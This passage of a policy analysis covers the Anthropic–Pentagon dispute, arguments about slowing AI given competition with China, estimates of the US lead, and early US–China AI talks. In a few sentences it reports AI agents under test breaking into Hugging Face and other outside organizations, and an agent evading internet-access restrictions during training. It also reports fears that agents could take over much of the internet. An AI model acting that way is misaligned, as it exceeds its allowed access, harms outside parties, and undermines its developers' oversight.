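The announcements alarmed customers with no connection to the military. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

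The full measures were in force for only about a month before Lin suspended most of them, so that estimate reflects a threatened loss more than an actual one. Investors do not seem to have considered the exclusion crippling. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since March, and in November the company raised $81.3 billion in what Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls the largest stock market listing ever. Anthropic might have been worth more without the dispute, and it still claims billions in lost business, but no court has confirmed a figure.

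Anthropic could afford to refuse because it earned little from government contracts. A company that sold mainly to the armed forces would probably have had to give in or close. But even Anthropic's outcome depended on the courts, because if Hegseth's original ban had stood, Amazon and other partners that also work for the Pentagon would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### Whether the government got the use it wanted

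Other suppliers gave the government most of what it wanted, though it did not get unrestricted use of Claude. Several of Anthropic's competitors accepted lawful use as the standard, but OpenAI says it kept limits much like Anthropic's. In an internal memorandum that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor on the day it replaced his company, but the looser wording of OpenAI's published contract terms gives his complaint some support. If OpenAI's stated limits hold in practice, the department has accepted much of what it refused when Anthropic was the supplier.

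The department needed time to switch suppliers. It kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The deadline to remove Claude was 1 September, and the department missed it for some of its classified work. On 20 November he told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

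In the same interview, Michael gave a broader account of what Anthropic had refused, saying that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield-management software. RedState, a conservative outlet that called the appeals ruling a significant win for the administration, reports that Anthropic allowed Claude's use in weapons development. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the company's terms. If Michael was describing the terms for military customers, the dispute covered much more of the military's ordinary work than the court record suggests.

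Anthropic has so far kept its restriction, but the restriction no longer limits the military because the department has mostly stopped using the product it covered. Much the same happened after Google left Project Maven.

### A limit on use and a limit on development

Anthropic objected to two uses of models it had already built, and the department never asked it to build new ones faster, so the dispute did not test a slowdown in AI development. In April, the company announced a more capable model, Mythos. Officials who had just excluded Anthropic as a security risk were soon discussing how to use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in software, and press reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

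A supply-chain designation would be a poor tool for ending a slowdown. It stops the government from buying a company's products, which may hurt the company but doesn't produce a new model. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may not apply to a developer that keeps its existing models running and only delays the next one, because it has not changed how any product works. The reasoning would fit better if the developer withdrew a model the military was already using.

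The Defense Production Act matters more for a slowdown, because Hegseth spoke of using it to compel a company to supply its product. He never invoked it, so no court has decided whether it could force a developer to hand over a model without restrictions. Ordering a company to train a model it considered too dangerous to build would go further, since the government would need the cooperation of the company's researchers as well as its product.

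## The China argument in decisions to slow AI

A common objection to slowing AI in the United States is that China would win if American companies held back. This argument sometimes persuades people who would otherwise have slowed down, and sometimes gives others a respectable reason for a decision they had already made. Motives are hard to observe, but it helps to ask whether the speaker had other reasons that would have been enough, and whether the speaker still acts on the argument when it is inconvenient.

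### From advisory commissions to the White House

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and called for much more federal spending on research. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia or China would honor one and partly because it thought a ban would be hard to define and verify. But it wanted the United States to declare that only a human may order the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

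In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence its first recommendation to Congress. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI companies and top priority for their supplies under defense procurement rules. It offered little evidence that China had such a program. Congress was not considering a slowdown at the time, so the China argument didn't defeat one, but it did encourage officials to start by asking how to acquire the technology first.

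The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", as the careers charity 80,000 Hours notes in *China's AI runs on American chips*. The plan called for removing rules that slow AI development, although it also asked agencies to test advanced models for national security risks. President Trump had wanted lighter regulation before China became the main reason for it, so the China argument mostly supported a policy he already preferred. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, saying it hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, a week before the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model.

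### Pause pledges and actual pauses

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training if it could not make its next models safe enough. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

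This is the argument about China applied to every rival. It probably changed the result, because Anthropic gave up a commitment it had kept for more than two years. But the competition that mattered was mainly domestic, because Anthropic's closest rivals were American. OpenAI and Google would have given it the same reason to revise its pledge even if China had not been competing.

OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work anyway. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organizations during tests, halted outside cyber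 evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. This time it paused training and testing of its most capable models, at what it later called a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. China was as much a competitor then as before, so rivalry doesn't prevent every pause. But each of these pauses followed a specific failure and was meant to be temporary, and a company can fix a security fault without deciding how much of its lead it is willing to lose.

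### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Dario Amodei made a more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), arguing that companies should deliberately improve their models more slowly. His two main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two would be valuable now but would have been of little use in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones.

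Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second might need the government to waive antitrust law, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). For the third, Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

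Competition with China limited how far the second step could go. In a passage discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei held that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed further, he thought, a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He had concluded that slowing down was necessary, but the risk of losing to China seems to have determined how far he would go without an agreement. He also wanted tighter export controls on chips, which would give American companies more room to slow down.

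### Refusals in Washington

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he told a House committee that the administration sought "the optimal growth rate" for AI. But he gave other reasons besides China. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he warned against regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors.

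House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The second claim would justify leaving the companies alone even if China had no AI industry. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. He wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on 21 September, then told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

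Trump's policy on chips is the best evidence that the China argument did not decide his position on slowing AI. Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, point out that he allowed sales to China of the advanced chips that Chinese developers need to catch up. A president who thought losing the lead was intolerable might be expected to restrict those sales. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, so the policy may be consistent with wanting to keep the lead. Feng, NPR's White House correspondent, also mentions Trump's closeness to technology executives and the roughly $1 trillion of investment in data centers that was helping to support the economy. Either could have led him to refuse a slowdown even without Chinese competition.

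Another refusal seems to have had little to do with China. According to the New Indian Express column, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August and persuaded him to stop a planned self-regulatory body because they thought it would entrench the three leading AI companies. The columnist gives no source for the calls. In late September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits. He was evidently willing to accept safety measures that didn't require companies to slow down.

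Some politicians do appear to be persuaded by the China argument itself. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman who had just lost his seat, said in late November that there "absolutely has to be guardrails". He adds, in CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, that the guardrails must be global, because the outcome would be obvious if American companies accepted limits and Chinese ones didn't. A credible Chinese commitment might change his vote, but it would be less likely to change the position of someone who also considers regulation harmful or the danger a hoax.

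### The November proposals and Congress

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could help to build its own successors, and it would slow the most capable models more generally. The fourth principle includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, except for some safety work. A government agency could extend the period. To slow the most capable models, Amodei preferred rules forbidding companies to train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of ability until they had adequate safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

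He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purposes were to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new leading model in research to make later models more capable. Smaller experiments continued during the delay, and dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work.

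The delay was a smaller sacrifice than it might appear, and outsiders can't easily check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date. But the post accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have brought legal penalties. The delay also fits within the ceiling Amodei set in September, since he thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do if safety required a delay longer than that lead.

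Amodei still rejected a full pause. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he also believed that AI would bring great benefits and that companies could build it safely. The China argument helps explain why he put limits on a one-sided slowdown, but his other two beliefs would lead him to oppose a permanent halt even if China agreed to one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He therefore proposes that the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined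 to race. The United States would thus weigh the risk of a Chinese lead only in deciding when to end the pause, not whether to begin it. This would be politically difficult because the government would have to pause before knowing whether China would respond.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI replied to Amodei within hours. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities, which society could relax as safeguards improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes AI from commercial, national and human perspectives, and acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in possessing the most capable systems. But neither of the two principles it proposes, as NDTV Profit summarizes them, depends on what China does. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it. The commitment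 is hard to compare with Amodei's because OpenAI did not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limits.

Congress had moved further on slowing China than on slowing American companies. At the start of December, lawmakers were negotiating whether to add three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, which they had to pass by the end of 2026. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that the bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict China's purchases of chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI supported all three. Amodei's waiting period was still a proposal, although Democratic victories in the November midterms had improved the chances of safety legislation.

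The export bills might make a slowdown easier to accept. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But the bills don't require American developers to use the extra time for safety. If Congress passes only the export bills, it will have accepted the China argument without adopting the slowdown that Amodei wanted the bills to support.

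### Security as a reason to hold back

Concern for security has also delayed AI models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. 80,000 Hours describes Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and says China was expected to match it within months. In September, OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model at the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The Commerce Department also limited access to two Anthropic models through export restrictions in June.

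A short American lead can thus be a reason to wait as well as to hurry. If other countries will soon have a model that can break into computer systems, defenders need time to repair those systems before anyone can use such a model widely. But these limits applied to the use of finished models, and researchers could continue working on the next ones.

Anthropic's six-week delay comes closer, because the company postponed the training itself, partly to keep others from stealing the model. A developer that finishes first gains little over China if a Chinese agency can copy the weights. Someone who cares only about staying ahead should therefore sometimes accept a delay that improves security. This reasoning supports only as much delay as the security work requires, and it weakens once the weights are well protected.

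### Whether race language helps create the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race has dangers separate from those of an actual race. Even if nobody is racing yet, they argued, the description can make governments and companies feel they must hurry, discourage them from taking time over safety, and make it harder to talk to supposed opponents, which can start a real race. They recommended presenting AI as a shared project for the common good. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that American claims of a decisive race with China for superintelligence went well beyond the evidence about what China was trying to do.

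The New Indian Express column describes a formal model of this concern in a paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The model has two competitors and varies the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about whether that advantage exists, and the harm from losing control of AI. As in the repeated game, an agreement is rational under fewer conditions when the winner's advantage is larger. A model can't show whether calling that advantage decisive changes anyone's behavior.

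Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what leading in AI means, since one country could have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories. He also says Amodei contradicts himself in his September essay by fearing that advanced AI could escape human control while imagining that it would obey China and help it dominate other countries. This objection is only partly fair, because Amodei warned that Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control and would be a military danger if they avoided it. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks how a lead of a few months would become military dominance. That would depend on factories, energy and trained forces as well as models.

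The language can also undermine Amodei's own plan. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argues that one can't expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate with them, but concedes that it did not examine political leaders. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) more bluntly accuses Amodei of stirring up an AI cold war, and notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

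Defenders of this language reply that the rivalry is real. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the Chinese and American armed forces plan against each other. These facts justify American concern, but they don't show that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence at any cost. Feng says that Chinese planning documents emphasize developing AI and applying it as fast as possible, and that a system capable of destroying humanity would arguably not serve China's interests.

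The effects of words are also hard to separate from the effects of actions. The United States began broad controls on advanced chip exports to China in 2022, and Chinese leaders would probably have treated them as hostile even if American officials had never mentioned a race. Critics are probably right that race language makes cooperation harder to defend at home, but there is much less evidence that it changed what China built.

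### How Chinese commentators read a slowdown

On 16 September the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which several experts treat the two sides of the American debate, Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal, as two ways to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". He predicted that no company would really slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings a cover for companies whose huge investments had not brought them an overwhelming advantage.

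Ma's prediction was too strong, because OpenAI had already announced one pause and the two companies announced others later. But the suspicion has some basis. Amodei called for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay, and described preserving the American lead as one of the benefits of pacing. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to accept second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it in second place permanently, and suggests threatening to restrict trade to encourage a mutual deal. Japan accepted a lower ratio in the naval treaties of the 1920s and later left, which is a discouraging precedent for limits that fix one side's inferiority.

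The Global Times is better evidence of what the party wants readers to hear than of what Chinese leaders would accept in private. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was less specific. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI and called for open and inclusive development. He neither offered to slow Chinese development nor ruled it out.

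Some Americans expect China to exploit a slowdown, and some Chinese commentators see a slowdown as containment. Each group can cite the other side as proof that it is right. Export controls add to this problem because they reassure Americans that the United States would keep its lead during a slowdown, which gives Chinese readers a reason to believe that keeping the lead is the slowdown's purpose. Some American analysts think a slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, who learn from American models and depend on American chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could slow down with less risk to its lead than many people assume.

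## Estimates of how a US slowdown would change the lead over China

Whether China would take the lead if American companies slowed down depends on how far ahead those companies are, how long they slow down, and how fast Chinese developers keep improving. Researchers have measured the lead many times, but they know much less about how a US slowdown would affect the pace of Chinese progress, which matters at least as much.

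### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates give the US lead in months. Researchers take a Chinese model, find the first American model that did equally well, and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many test scores. It finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Comparing a single pair of models gives only a rough estimate. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored about the same as a Google model from March 2025, which suggests a delay of eight months, but the uncertainty in its score means the true delay could be anywhere from about seven to 12 months.

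Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed by four months on average, or eight index points. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, but this is not a comparison of countries. The four-month figure counts backward to when the best closed models had the scores that open models have now. Counting forward gives a longer gap. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a developer eight points behind would need about seven months to reach today's best model. The forward count is more relevant to a slowdown because it estimates how long a follower would take to catch a leader that had stopped.

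The gap also varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking ability. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the latest American jump in cyber ability. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests the warning was sensible. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was still far behind at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models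 by a wide margin*.

CAISI had earlier estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was eight months behind across five fields and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda and notes that an independent index showed a steady gap.

Some analysts give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 percent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent in October. These percentages don't convert into months. On Epoch's index, eight points is only about 5 percent of a leading model's score, but it represents seven months of progress.

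Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap between the US and China might widen to nine months.

ChinaTalk estimates the US lead over China in AI at six to seven months. It says the true lead may be about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

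### How followers gain from leaders

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American developers if they couldn't follow them closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind a leader.

The estimate builds on work by IFP, an American think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, or compute, as their Chinese counterparts, and IFP calculates that this alone should give them a 13-month lead. It estimates that Chinese developers recover 6.5 months of that through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute adds about three months to the lead, and distillation helps as much as having four times the compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that distillation makes compute several times more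 effective but doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage. The two estimates agree fairly well, though both rely partly on the same experiments by DeepSeek.

In those experiments, DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters (a measure of size) scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. How well distillation works depends on how many outputs the developer can obtain and how much compute it has for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so distillation reduces the need for chips but doesn't remove it.

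Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million suspicious interactions to three Chinese companies using over 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers also make genuine innovations.

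Followers save effort in other ways too. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several companies built their own within months. Once they knew the method worked, they could skip many failed experiments. ChinaTalk adds that specialized training data often becomes much cheaper a few months after the leading companies buy it. Published research and gossip spread ideas, and spies may steal secrets or a model's weights. Smuggled or rented American chips also help, although they would help a developer even if it had no one to follow.

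American companies have made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. ChinaTalk expects some distillation to continue because resellers offer access through foreign intermediaries and a model's actions in coding tasks remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

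An expert quoted by DW argues that chip restrictions forced Chinese developers to become "more creative and efficient". Epoch doubts that this gives them an overall advantage. Companies with more compute can run more experiments, pay more for researchers and copy Chinese ideas.

### A formula for the remaining lead

Let L be the American lead in months and D the length of the slowdown. Let u and f be the speeds at which American and Chinese developers improve during the slowdown, as shares of the earlier American pace. The lead at the end is

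L + D(u − f)

The table applies this to a 12-month slowdown. The first result starts from a lead of 6.5 months. The second starts from nine months, which is Epoch's seven-month average plus ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models.

| American speed (u) | Chinese speed (f) | Final lead if L = 6.5 | Final lead if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | −5.5 | −3 |
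| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

With a 6.5-month lead, American companies could work at half speed for a year and still be about half a month ahead, even if Chinese developers kept up their full earlier pace. If American companies stopped completely for the year, that Chinese pace would leave them 5.5 months behind. They would keep some of their lead only if Chinese developers slowed to less than about 54% of their earlier pace.

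Many proposed safety rules would hardly slow American AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists requirements such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model can hack infrastructure, and calls them relatively cheap. If rules like these slowed American companies by 2 percent, the lead would shrink by about a week each year.

### Whether Chinese speed would fall too

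If Chinese developers depend on American progress, f should fall when u does, though the China argument usually treats f as fixed. Suppose a year-long American stop took away the whole benefit Chinese developers get from following, which is about seven months of progress. They would advance five months instead of 12, which makes f about 0.42, and the United States would still lead by 1.5 months.

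That is probably too favorable to the United States. Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already on the market until their own were as good. They might close most of the gap at nearly their usual speed and slow down only near the frontier, where they would have nobody left to copy. Epoch similarly argues that copying and distillation mainly help a developer catch up, and that overtaking requires faster innovation. An American stop would therefore make it easier for China to catch up than to build a large lead.

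Chinese speed could also rise. Companies increasingly use AI to develop better AI, and the Chinese company MiniMax says one of its models assisted in its own training (CNAS, 2026). If the United States limited this practice while China expanded it, f could exceed 1. At u = 0.5 and f = 1.5, American companies would end the year 5.5 months behind, the same as after a complete US stop with f = 1.

### Limits on inputs and delays in release

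ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. One limits what companies can put into development, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI in AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further improvement takes several times more compute than the last. On IFP's figures, halving American compute would reduce the US compute advantage from 16 times to eight and shorten the lead by about three months. This loss would happen once, whereas halving the speed of progress would shorten the lead by six months every year. A cap that froze American compute while Chinese compute kept growing would reduce the lead more, by another three months each time Chinese compute doubled.

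In the other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but hold each model back longer for safety tests. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay every release by an extra six. Chinese developers would get new models to learn from about six months later, so the gap between the two countries' released models may hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap, which includes unreleased models, would probably hold and might widen. American companies would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

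Delaying release looks like the safer choice for preserving the US lead, but it gives up much of the purpose of a slowdown. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. Companies could still use unreleased models to build more powerful ones, which is one of the dangers that led Amodei to call for pacing. Delaying release also doesn't stop a spy from copying a model before it comes out.

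### Forecasts that China will catch up

Most forecasts of China catching up assume that American companies continue at full speed, so they don't directly test ChinaTalk's conclusion. The forecasters are still less confident than the people making the political argument. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20 percent chance of passing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, thought China could realistically catch up in that time. Others expect it much sooner. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, one technology executive said the gap between open and closed models would soon disappear, but he was extrapolating from a trend in AISI's cyber results alone.

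AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives a more serious reason to worry about a slowdown, arguing that China could catch up or take the lead if it concentrated its compute better than the United States did. In its scenario, a single Chinese project has 10 percent of the world's AI compute and the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent, so the United States is still modestly ahead. A slowdown that halved the American project's share would leave that project with no more compute than the Chinese one.

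Halving American compute would shorten the US lead over China by about three months on IFP's figures, and could eliminate the US compute advantage in the AI Futures scenario. IFP's figures cover the compute that companies have now, while the AI Futures scenario assumes that China pools most of its compute in a national project. Evidence that Beijing was building such a project would greatly weaken the case for the US to slow down unilaterally.

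### Chip supply

Chinese developers train models on Nvidia chips they already own, chips they rent abroad, smuggled chips and chips made in China. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has restricted the rentals by requiring a license to supply covered chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). To limit smuggling, the rule also requires licenses for shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

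The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports early evidence from unnamed sources. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's speed would halve, to just below the 0.54 at which the American lead survives a year-long stop. Z.ai, another leading developer, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of safeguards against distillation.

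These reports don't establish that f would be 0.5 for China as a whole. The lead depends on the fastest Chinese developer, and Moonshot relies unusually heavily on foreign data centers. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said that other developers combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

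China's own chips remain much weaker. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at a computing speed of 2 petaflops in its fastest mode, and Nvidia's Rubin at 35 to 50, depending on the task. By these figures, China would need roughly 20 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin, and more if connecting them wasted some of their computing power. In April 2026, Epoch thought the overall gap was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years, but it was less sure about later years.

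China's stockpile of chips helps it most in a short slowdown. Export controls can't remove chips already in China, so they may reduce f only slightly in the first months, and more as American companies install newer hardware. The chip sales to China that Trump allowed also weaken those controls.

### The assumptions that decide the result

In the table's middle case, where u is 0.5 and f is 0.75, a lead of 6.5 months falls to 3.5 months after a year. If the initial lead was actually four months, one month remains, and if it was nine, six remain. Changing f has a slightly larger effect, with a final lead of 6.5 months at f = 0.5 and half a month at f = 1. Over two years the effect of f doubles, while the effect of an error in the initial lead stays the same.

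Chinese speed is therefore the most important unknown in a long slowdown, and nobody can observe how it would change until American companies slow down. A government could limit the risk by slowing for a few months at a time and testing new Chinese models as they appeared. If f doesn't exceed 1, a three-month stop can't shorten the lead by more than three months.

### A lead in models and a military advantage

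A better model gives an armed force an advantage only once it is in use. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the spread of AI through an economy would very likely matter more than innovation in determining which country gained, but it couldn't tell whether the United States or China was ahead in spreading it. When the Pentagon still took 18 months or more to bring a product onto its classified networks, a 6.5-month lead would have been worth little unless Chinese forces were nearly as slow.

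An attacker might prefer a less capable model if it is much cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a full run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

A short lead in AI models is most likely to matter militarily in hacking, because a capable model can find and exploit software flaws without new factories or weapons. A slowdown that let Chinese developers catch up would leave defenders less time to prepare, unless American companies used the delay to help repair the software their models could attack.

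## US–China talks and the verification of an AI agreement

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI more often in the second half of 2026 than ever before. Their published accounts mention human control, emergency communication and methods of testing models, but not slowing development or the inspections that a mutual limit would require.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. They issued no joint text, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither government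 offered a way to verify the agreement, which would have required each to show the other how it launches its missiles.

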